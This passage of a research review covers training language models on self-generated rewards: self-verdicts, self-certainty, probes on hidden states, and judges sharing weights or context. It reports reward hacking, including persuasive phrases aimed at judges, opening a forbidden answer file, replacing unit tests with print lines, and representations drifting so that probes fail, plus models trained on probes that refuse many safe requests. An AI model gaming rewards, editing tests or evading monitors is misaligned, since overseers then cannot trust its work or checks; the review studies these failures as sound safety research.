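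They then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploit acquiescence, a tendency to say yes that psychologists know from questionnaires.

The judge was changing too, so it may also have become more lenient. But leniency can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell from its peak when the judge was a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 model. Averaging the verdicts of four judges, three of them frozen models from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model learned phrases that drew favorable verdicts from most of the judges.

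Giving the judge a few known answers worked much better. On some prompts, the researchers included the correct answer when they asked the judge for its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable in long training when they did this on 10% of prompts. It declined only slightly when they did it on 1%, or about one prompt in each batch of 96.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose the judge detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, so the reward is log 0.001, or −6.9. On a prompt without a known answer, a persuasive phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reward by only about 0.1. One such wrong answer could therefore cancel the benefit of the phrase on about 70 other prompts.

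Known answers also act as ordinary labels for the generator, so a researcher would need to compare these runs with training on the known answers alone to find out how much the other 90% or 99% of the verdicts contribute.

Self-verdicts are more clearly useful for qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on reading-comprehension questions, rewarding it for matching the key and for giving answers that it judged the passage to support. They then tested it on questions from FaithEval, in which the passage contradicts common knowledge. Accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for training on the key alone and 28.2% before training. However, average accuracy on the original kinds of question was lower than with the key alone, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%.

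In another experiment, the model saw the correct answer during training and a random answer during testing. Models trained only for correctness learned to justify whatever answer they were given. When the judge instead checked whether the solution followed logically from the question, the model still got over 80% of the test questions right.

### Self-certainty as a reward

A confidence reward such as self-certainty doesn't need a separate verdict. An answer's self-certainty is the average over its tokens. For one token, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from the uniform distribution to the model's prediction:

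self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pⱼ is the probability of token j. With a vocabulary of just three tokens, it works out as follows:

| Probabilities of the three tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 0.8, 0.199, 0.001 | 1.82 |

The score is the same whether the most likely token is right or wrong. It is also very sensitive to unlikely tokens. The top token is no more likely in the last row than in the second, but the score is more than three times as high because one of the other tokens is very unlikely.

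In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with Intuitor, a method whose only reward is self-certainty. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset without the answers, and compared the results with GRPO training that used the answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH test problems.

| Model | Before training | Trained on self-certainty | Trained on the answer key |
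|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

The jump for Qwen2.5-1.5B is not mainly a gain in mathematical ability, since before training the model often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and got only 0.2% of the much easier GSM8K problems right. The results for the other models are harder to dismiss. Training on self-certainty also raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on programming problems from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the answer key left it at 8.5%. The 7B model did not show this advantage, scoring 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with the answer key.

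Self-certainty separated Qwen2.5-3B's right answers from its wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after training on the answer key, so Intuitor training didn't simply make the model more confident about everything.

### How the way of using the score matters

Zhao and colleagues also tried raising self-certainty directly, by using its negative as the training loss. This amounts to following the second term of the gradient, because it changes the model's confidence in the text without favouring one answer over another. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intuitor uses self-certainty only to compare answers to the same question, which corresponds to the first term. Its training remained stable in the same comparison.

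When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to calculate self-certainty, the model being trained learned within about 100 steps to end its answers with an extra problem it had already solved. This easy text raised the average certainty, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model was the scorer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

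Intuitor experiments with larger models suggest that updating the scorer during training can help but may not be enough by itself. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to start an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given. Intuitor training with the original settings made this worse, even though the scorer was the current model. Training became stable with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 sampled answers per question.

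Other confidence measures failed in different ways. Rewarding low entropy, meaning predictions concentrated on a few tokens, led Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat one character. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removed that bias but encouraged overly long answers.

### Early gains and later losses

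Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several Qwen models on three confidence rewards, including self-certainty. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below where it had started. They checked whether the early improvement came from better reasoning by counting right answers separately from answers in the required format. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, the results were:

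| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would count 28 more correct answers at step 20, but the number of right answers in any format had fallen by two. The model had learned to format its answers correctly without solving more problems. Zhang and colleagues report 235 right answers at step 40, but their breakdown by format adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so they seem to have swapped the two totals.

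They explain the decline as a shift from too little confidence to too much. At first, greater confidence stops the model from rambling and helps it finish within the length limit. Later, it makes the model use fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where it reconsiders a step. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, these words became more than a third less frequent over 80 training steps. The drop fits this explanation but doesn't prove that losing these words caused the mistakes.

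Later experiments found much larger drops. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In another of their comparisons, accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

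In one of their examples, a model became more certain while making a simple mistake. The problem involves the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. An early version of the model listed all five and solved the problem. After further training, the model correctly calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but then left 142 off its list and checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its average self-certainty on the problem rose from 93.74 to 101.60.

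Lu, Yang and colleagues also use a small mathematical model to show why accuracy can rise before it collapses. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. At first, 80% are wrong and uncertain, 19% are right and fairly certain, and 1% are wrong and very certain. Training on certainty makes the second kind more likely relative to the first, and the third more likely relative to the second:

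| Stage of training | Wrong, uncertain | Right, fairly certain | Wrong, very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Peak accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% |

Accuracy improves while right answers mostly replace low-confidence mistakes. It falls once very high-confidence mistakes, which were rare at the start, begin to replace the right answers. The relative scores of the three kinds of answer never change in this example, so accuracy can fall without the judge becoming more lenient. The example shows only that this can happen, since real models produce far more kinds of answer and their scores do change.

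### When self-scores improve a model

The early gains depend on the model already being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards based on a model's own signals strengthen preferences it already has, which helps when those preferences are mostly right. Beyond what the model knows, every such method tested in the paper eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings. Zhao and colleagues saw a simple case of this with Llama-3.2-3B-Base. Its near-zero accuracy on MATH did not improve with Intuitor, probably because the model had not learned to handle chat-style prompts.

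Rewards based on a vote likewise help only if the model tends towards the right answer. A developer can treat a model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. For Qwen2.5-3B, training this way did as well on MATH as training with the real key, at 63.6%. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* cites work in which long training on majority votes also ended in reward hacking and collapse.

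Confidence rewards also help only if the model has room to improve. Zhang and colleagues found that they did little for instruction-tuned models, whose predictions are already concentrated on fewer tokens. To test this, they mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. The base model and mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned weights improved, while a mixture with 20% showed little or no improvement. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the mixtures' lower entropy, but models with more of the tuned weights may also have had fewer formatting errors to fix. The pattern has exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive training in mathematics, kept improving in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

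Being more selective about which answers to reward can make the gains last longer. Lu, Yang and colleagues sort the tokens in each answer by certainty and compare answers at ten points along this ranking. An answer beats another if it is more certain at eight or more of these points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible answers to the same question. Answers shorter than 550 tokens are ineligible. Across 12 mathematics and science benchmarks, this method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 39.2% to a peak of 46.6%, and accuracy was 45.3% at the end of training. Training on the answer key gave 43.8%. Discarding answers at random didn't have the same effect. When the researchers dropped 40% of the answers this way, Intuitor's accuracy on MATH still ended at 15.1%.

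Stopping training early is the simplest way to avoid a collapse, but the reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising after accuracy has peaked. A developer needs at least a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes using the step at which a model collapses as a quick sign of how much it already knows. The paper still recommends these rewards for test-time training, in which a model adapts to a particular set of unlabelled questions.

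If answers are available for training, self-certainty may be most useful as a first stage. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems in two passes, using self-certainty as the training signal in the first and the answer key in the second. The model reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. Averaging the two signals in a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from one pass with the answer key alone.

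## Training a model on scores read from hidden states

A probe can also supply the training reward by reading hidden states from either the model being trained or a frozen copy of it. Two 2026 studies by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models' internals, tested such rewards on open models.

### How RLFR works

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to hallucinate less, meaning to state fewer false claims as fact. Their method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), trains the model to repair its own false claims:

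1. Gemma writes a long answer to a question that calls for many facts, and a probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. The method flags any claim that scores at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, Gemma sees the flagged claim and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that does so. During training it writes 32 versions for each claim.
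4. A probe for corrections or a probe for retractions estimates the chance that the passage has dealt with the false claim.
5. Training makes the versions that scored above the group's average more likely.

In one answer, Gemma called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion. The trained model then added "actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven.

The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It picked out about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers without searching the web, then checked each claim twice with web search. About 23% were false. It also used web search to grade about 660,000 attempts by the original Gemma to correct or retract a false claim. Only 15% of the corrections worked, compared with 69% of the retractions. The probes, which are small attention networks rather than linear probes, learned to predict Gemini's labels and grades from Gemma's hidden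 states. The two that supply the reward each reached an AUROC of 0.88. The reward therefore predicts, with little compute, the label or grade Gemini would give after a web search.

The reward depends on both the probe's score and whether the original Gemma, prompted as a judge, rates each passage as readable and specific. An unreadable passage gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, whatever the probe's score would have been. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they can earn at most 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections. A further penalty discourages large shifts in the model's word choices. These extra terms make it harder for the model to earn a high reward by writing nonsense that happens to score well on a probe.

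### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report that Gemma became 58% less likely to hallucinate when run together with the probes. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs on 999 new prompts, show how the total builds up:

| Setup | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
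| The same, counting repaired claims as removed and spoiled true claims as added | 7.4 |

Training alone reduced false claims by only 10%. The largest drop came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, because a model that has just withdrawn one claim makes fewer false claims afterwards. It also makes slightly fewer claims in total, about 59 per answer instead of 64. With the same probes and insertions, Gemma made 31% fewer false claims without training and about 57% fewer with it. Choosing the best of 32 passages for each claim increased the reduction by about one more percentage point.

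Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the outcome with the same prompts and tools it had used to produce the training labels, so the final figures can't reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but didn't report an error rate.

Training also made the model more likely to back down from true claims, which the headline figure doesn't show. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were true. The original Gemma stood by these claims 29% to 44% of the time, and the trained model less than 1%. Keeping a claim always earned zero reward, so the model learned to back down whenever a probe flagged one. The average harm is small, at about one spoiled true claim per answer, but in about 3% of answers a mistaken retraction derailed the rest. In an answer about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v.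 United States*, the model said it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

The probes were about 90 times cheaper per scored passage than Gemini with web search would have been. That comparison covers scoring during training but not the labels. If each labelling request cost as much as one search at the price Prasad and colleagues assume, the labels would have cost about $58,000. Including that cost, a single training run would be five or six times cheaper than grading with Gemini. The saving grows if a developer reuses the probes.

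When prompted to grade passages, Gemma was a much weaker guide than the probes. The original Gemma wrote 256 passages for each flagged false claim, and Prasad and colleagues chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own marks out of ten. The chosen passage properly corrected or retracted the claim 34% of the time with the probes and 22% with Gemma's marks, compared with 17% for a single passage. In an earlier version of the project, a model they trained on Gemma's marks hallucinated more. Because of the cost, they did not repeat that run with the final method. The probes had the advantage of hundreds of thousands of graded examples, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states alone made the difference.

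### Current and frozen readers

A probe computes its score from the hidden states of a model called the reader. The reader can be the model being trained or a model whose weights stay fixed. This choice determines how training can raise the score.

Suppose a probe for cheating gives a passage a score of 5, based on the hidden states of a model that reads the passage. If that model is frozen, the passage will always score 5, and the model being trained can lower its score only by writing something else. If the model being trained also does the reading, training can change the hidden states that the passage produces, so that the same words later score 2. The model would then look more honest without behaving any differently.

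When the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the developer can either treat each score as a fixed number or pass gradients through the probe. Passing gradients through the probe adds a term to the gradient that directly rewards changing the hidden states to raise the score. Treating the score as fixed removes this direct pressure, although the hidden states can still shift as the weights change.

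"Frozen" does not always mean a frozen copy of the model in training. The experiments used these readers:

| Experiment | Model in training | Frozen reader |
|---|---|---|
| RLFR | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Copy of the original Gemma-3-12B-IT |
| Number game | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model from the same developer |
| Harmful requests | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Copy of the original Mistral model |
| Harmful requests | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, altered to stop it refusing | Copy of the altered Llama model |

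The frozen reader in the number game was therefore a separate judge, and that version of the experiment was not self-judging.

### Cheating in a number game

The number game and the harmful requests come from Goodfire's second study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In the game, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers into a target. The prompt stated only a range that contained the target. A file in the same folder held the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. Solving the game on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, on the second 0.9, and on later attempts less. The model could earn the full reward without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

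With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the share it solved honestly fell to zero. Discarding every attempt that opened the file prevented this in only one of three runs.

The researchers then subtracted an internal score from the reward. They fitted a probe to tell forbidden file requests from permitted ones, and took its highest reading during each attempt. They expressed that reading as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for a group of 32 attempts:

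new reward = old reward − 0.4 × (reading − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group's average reading is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. An attempt that opens the file and solves the puzzle at once has a reading of 6, so its reward drops from 1 to 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. An honest attempt that needs two tries has a reading of 2, so its reward rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. Honest solving now pays better. (The penalty shrinks when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, and disappears when they are identical.)

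Cheating nearly vanished with every version of this penalty, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. A penalty based on a random direction in the hidden states made no difference, so the effect depended on what the probe had learned.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on. In each puzzle, a file that the models were forbidden to open contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, and the model with ordinary number-game training opened it in 99%. Models trained with an internal penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. Models that served as their own reader solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly, and the model with the frozen reader solved 71%. The frozen reader was also a different model with almost four times as many weights, so freezing may not explain the higher rate.

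The training methods differed more in their effect on the probe. Fel and colleagues took attempts written by the original model, ran them through each trained model, and applied the original probe to the new hidden states. The text was the same each time, so any loss of accuracy came from changes inside the model. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden requests and its accuracy on permitted ones, so guessing gives 0.5. It fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients had passed through the probe, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 otherwise. A new linear probe, fitted to the trained model's hidden states, scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the models still represented the difference between forbidden and permitted requests.

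A log of opened files would show this form of cheating with certainty, so nobody would need a probe to catch it. That certainty makes the game a good test, because the researchers always knew whether the model had cheated. But the game doesn't show how well a probe would work on cheating that leaves no such record.

### Harmful requests

In the number game, the probe's score adjusted a reward for solving the puzzle. In the experiments on harmful requests, the score was the only reward, and training also penalized the model for moving too far from a reference model. Fel and colleagues scored each token along the direction from the average hidden state of safe answers to the average for harmful ones.

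A single token is rarely harmful by itself, so the method also penalizes each token for some of the harm that follows it. If the readings for three tokens in a row are 0, 1 and 4, and the weight halves with each step ahead, the first token's penalty is 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. The second token's is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the third's is 4. Looking only a few tokens ahead worked best. Looking further ahead spread the penalty over the whole opening of the answer.

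The researchers compared this reward with an earlier method by Libon and colleagues, which passes gradients through a probe on the current model and refits the probe after every update. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and comes from StrongREJECT, an automatic grader. In the forced-opening test, the researchers wrote the first words of the answer so that the model seemed to have already agreed to the request.

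| Model and training | Harm score | Harm score, forced opening | New safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 86% | 0.52 |
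| Llama, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.02 | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen reader almost eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models also refused more safe requests. From each method's training runs, Fel and colleagues chose the version with the lowest harm score that still answered at least 80% of a set of safe requests. The frozen-reader models refused 14% to 20% of that set. On safe requests not used in that choice, the Mistral model refused a third. Fel and colleagues describe this as "a few more refusals", which understates the Mistral result.

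The probe did not need a frozen reader to stay effective. When the current model served as the reader and the program treated its scores as fixed numbers, the harm scores were almost as low as with a frozen reader, and the original probe's AUROC was again 0.84 to 0.85. To isolate the effect of the gradients, the researchers added a penalty to a run with a frozen reader, passing gradients through a probe on the current model. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Each setting had only one run, but the number game showed the same pattern with three.

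Probes that detected harmful text well did not necessarily make good rewards. With a frozen reader, rewards based on ordinary probes left harm scores of 0.31 to 0.44 in the forced-opening test, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for rewards based on the difference between averages. Fel and colleagues suggest that a reward should follow the main change that harmful content makes to the hidden states. A probe fitted to classify examples may instead rely on small differences that happen to separate them well.

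Freezing the reader did not stop the answers from getting worse with longer training. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the harm score was still 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. But the models now answered harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases, up to the limit of 256 tokens. Asked for a defamatory article, the Llama model produced "This information is not ethical or legal guidance is not appropriate" and continued similarly. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. Neither the harm score nor the probe reflected the problem, because nonsensical text about ethics isn't harmful.

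After 400 updates of training Mistral through the probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The model's text had also broken down. The method ignores any token whose hidden state is more than twice the normal size, and training had enlarged the hidden states until many tokens passed that limit. The measured penalty could therefore fall even if those tokens were as harmful as before.

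### Tests by other researchers

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied internal scores at Rutgers University, independently of Goodfire. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that tested their solutions. Both models first tried to cheat by writing new tests, but their own solutions failed those tests too. The models then went back to solving the problems, found most of them too hard, and returned to cheating with a better method, which was to replace the tests with lines that only printed a message. When the researchers gave Phi-4-mini easier problems, it kept solving them honestly.

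To detect the cheating, Wu and Tang derived a "shortcut" direction in the hidden states from 60 pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. The direction separated cheating programs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for formality, wordiness and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. A developer could therefore build such a detector before seeing any examples of the cheating, whereas Goodfire's number-game probe needed labelled file requests.

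During training, Wu and Tang reduced the reward of programs with an above-average shortcut score. Unlike in Goodfire's number game, they gave no bonus to programs with a below-average score, because a model might learn to earn it by lowering its score instead of solving the problem. They report that this penalty suppressed cheating more reliably than removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model was writing.

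They also found that the shortcut direction hardly moved during training. Its cosine similarity before and after was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. But they measured this in models trained without the penalty, so the result shows that learning to cheat doesn't disturb the direction, but a penalty on the direction still might.

An internal score can also fail when the model isn't trained on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (ICML 2026) tested one in simulation on Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, to find features that correlated with success in a small pilot. The robot then chose, from several possible movements, the one that scored highest on those features. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task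 in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four.

Four trials are very few, and part of the loss came from the sampling method used to generate the alternatives, which succeeded in only three of the four trials without any scoring. Still, the experiment illustrates that a feature can be more active when a robot succeeds even if increasing its activity doesn't make the robot succeed.

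### Does training on a probe ruin it?

Many safety researchers want to use probes to check whether a finished model is deceptive or dangerous, and using the same probes in training could make that check unreliable. Suppose a model has a bad habit, and training punishes the model whenever a probe detects it. The model can improve its score by dropping the habit or by representing it in a form the probe misses. Training favours whichever change is easier to reach, and the developer can't use the probe to tell which one happened. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that critics, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, have seen this as a reason to avoid such training altogether.

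Goodfire's reply changed between the two studies. In a post about RLFR, Prasad and colleagues argued that the problem doesn't have to arise if the probe runs on a frozen model. No gradient can pass through the probe, so the model learns to write text that scores well, and training does not directly reward it for disguising its hidden states. As evidence, they ran the reward probes on the trained Gemma's hidden states and found them as useful for choosing good corrections as they were on the original model's. They concluded that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The paper more cautiously allows that longer training might change this.

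Fel and colleagues accept that the escape happens, but argue that developers can detect it. They say a concept can move to a new direction, where a refitted linear probe finds it again, take a form that only a more flexible classifier can detect, or disappear from the probed layer. Their experiments on the number game and harmful requests mostly showed the first outcome. They add that ordinary training already puts pressure on monitoring tools, for instance when a developer changes the reward after noticing a model cheat. They leave open whether their results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

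The evidence partly supports this reply. In both of Goodfire's language-model experiments that passed gradients through a probe, doing so damaged the probe, and keeping the gradients out prevented most of the damage. But keeping them out may not be enough. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a probe's readings drifted in Qwen3-4B even when the probe affected only the reward.

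Refitting also helps less than the recovered scores suggest, because a new probe needs labelled examples. Fel and colleagues already had labelled examples of forbidden file requests and harmful answers, but a developer who fears that a model has learned some unknown way to cheat has none of that behaviour. The tests also used text that the trained models had not written, so they show that the models still represented familiar good and bad examples differently, not that a refitted probe would detect a new kind of bad behaviour.

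Goodfire's post on RLFR ends with an advertisement for Silico, a platform for designing models with the help of their internals. Customers would have less reason to buy Silico if training on internals made models harder to check, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether it does. The company did publish results that count against the practice, including the damaged probes and the degenerate answers.

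A spare probe kept out of training may not give an independent check. In the experiments on harmful requests, the penalty that passed gradients through the probe acted on layer 19, yet original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a spare probe on another of those layers would have failed too. The degenerate answers need a different check. The original probe still worked on the models that gave them, and only reading the answers or testing the models on safe requests revealed the problem.

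## Is a judge that shares more with the generator easier to exploit?

A judge can share pretraining, context or weights with the generator, and each could make it easier to exploit. Models with similar pretraining make some of the same errors, so the judge may accept the mistakes the generator tends to make. A judge that sees the generator's conversation may interpret the task the same way. If the two share weights, each training update can change how the judge scores answers as well as the answers themselves.

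A model that grades its own work in the same conversation has all three problems, so comparing it with an outside judge can't show which one matters. A few experiments change one kind of sharing and keep the rest fixed.

### Shared weights

Zhu and colleagues tested how much it matters that training changes the judge. Llama-3.1-8B answered safety-related questions and judged whether its own answers were safe, over three rounds of self-rewarding training. They measured answer quality as the share of answers that the oracle, GPT-5, rated safe, and self-reward fidelity as the share on which the model's judgment matched the oracle's.

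Before training, quality was 89.9% and fidelity 84.8%. The researchers lowered fidelity in the first round by flipping a random share of the model's correct verdicts. Flipping 15% of them, for example, left 72.1% of all verdicts correct (0.848 × 0.85). The researchers then stopped flipping verdicts and compared two judges of the new answers, the updated model and a frozen copy of the original. Both setups shared the same first update. The table shows how quality changed after that update, in percentage points.

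| Correct verdicts flipped in round one | Fidelity in round one | Later change, self-judging | Later change, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 20% | 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the last row, quality ended at 11.6% with self-judging and about 54% with a frozen judge. Two stress tests that altered the training questions gave similar results. After the first round, quality fell by another 12.9 and 9.3 points with self-judging, but rose by 0.3 and 1.6 points with a frozen judge.

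The frozen judge limits the damage because it goes back to its original verdicts, which were right about 85% of the time. The updated model has learned from the flipped verdicts, so its judgements get worse along with its answers, and the temporary fault becomes a lasting one. The experiment is weaker evidence about permanent faults, because verdicts were flipped at random and for only one round. A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and training can exploit repeated mistakes in a frozen judge too.

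Shared weights can also help. When the researchers flipped nothing, self-judging raised quality to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%. With the frozen judge, quality reached 91.5% and fidelity stayed at 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues explain both outcomes by comparing two gradients, one for the model's error as a generator and one for its error as a judge. For a small update of step size η that follows the generator's gradient:

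change in the judge's error ≈ −η × (generator's gradient · judge's gradient)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and an update that improves the answers also improves the judge. Bad verdicts can turn the generator's gradient until the product is negative, and the update then makes the judge worse. This describes a single step and doesn't prove that the errors will build up over many rounds.

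Over three rounds of self-judging, the quality of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.3 points at 80.6% fidelity and fell by 13.3 points at 72.1%, so the switch from improvement to decline came between those two levels. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B stopped improving at around 75% to 77%. Its fidelity was only 71.8% to begin with, so self-judging cut its quality from 88.6% to 45.4% even without any flipped verdicts. The threshold depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't use 80% as a general pass mark. A developer can measure fidelity with fairly few labelled answers, since estimates from 256 of them had a standard deviation of between 1 and 2 points.

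Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Projection Decoupling Defense, keeps one model as both generator and judge but limits how far an update can change its verdicts. At the start of each round, the method finds the directions in which changing the weights would affect the model's verdicts on 16 fixed question–answer pairs. It then halves the part of each update that lies in those directions. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's quality after three rounds.

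| Judge | Ordinary training | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Updated model with the defence | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen copy | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Freezing the judge, which is much simpler, worked about as well. It did slightly better in this stress test and slightly worse in the same test on Qwen2.5-7B (79.4% against 81.7%). These are single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. In ordinary training of Llama-3.2-3B, quality ended at 84.4% with the defence, still below where it started, and at 45.4% without it.

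A frozen judge can limit how much the generator improves. In Soft-SVeRL, it prevented the collapse but brought no improvement. *J-Zero* (2026) trained the judge alongside the generator and attributes longer-lasting gains than those from a frozen judge to this joint training. Its judge had separate weights, so updating the generator did not also update the judge.

### Shared context

The main evidence on shared context is an experiment with much older models. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to edit 23 college application essays written by people, with the same model as author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge marked the essay out of ten and gave written advice, then the author rewrote the essay. No weights changed, so any drift had to come from the conversation.

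The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays for each model. Three people marked each essay using the judge's rubric, and nobody marked two versions of the same essay. The same language model also marked each essay in a fresh context, as an "offline" judge.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the conversation started out giving marks close to the human markers' and ended up giving much higher ones. Its marks levelled off high, while the human marks fell in the last round. The offline judge had the same weights but stayed close to the human marks, so shared weights alone can't explain the inflated marks. Human markers agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw no lasting improvement in depth, detail or style after the first rewrite.

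The gap between judge and human marks was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. It was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. These unequal pairs saw more rounds in total than the pairs in which both roles saw one, so the length of the history can't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that matching histories lead the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

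That explanation is plausible, but 23 essays per combination is a small sample. A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ. GPT-4's marks were also less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and the human marks for its essays rose again in the later rounds, so the result may not apply to current models.

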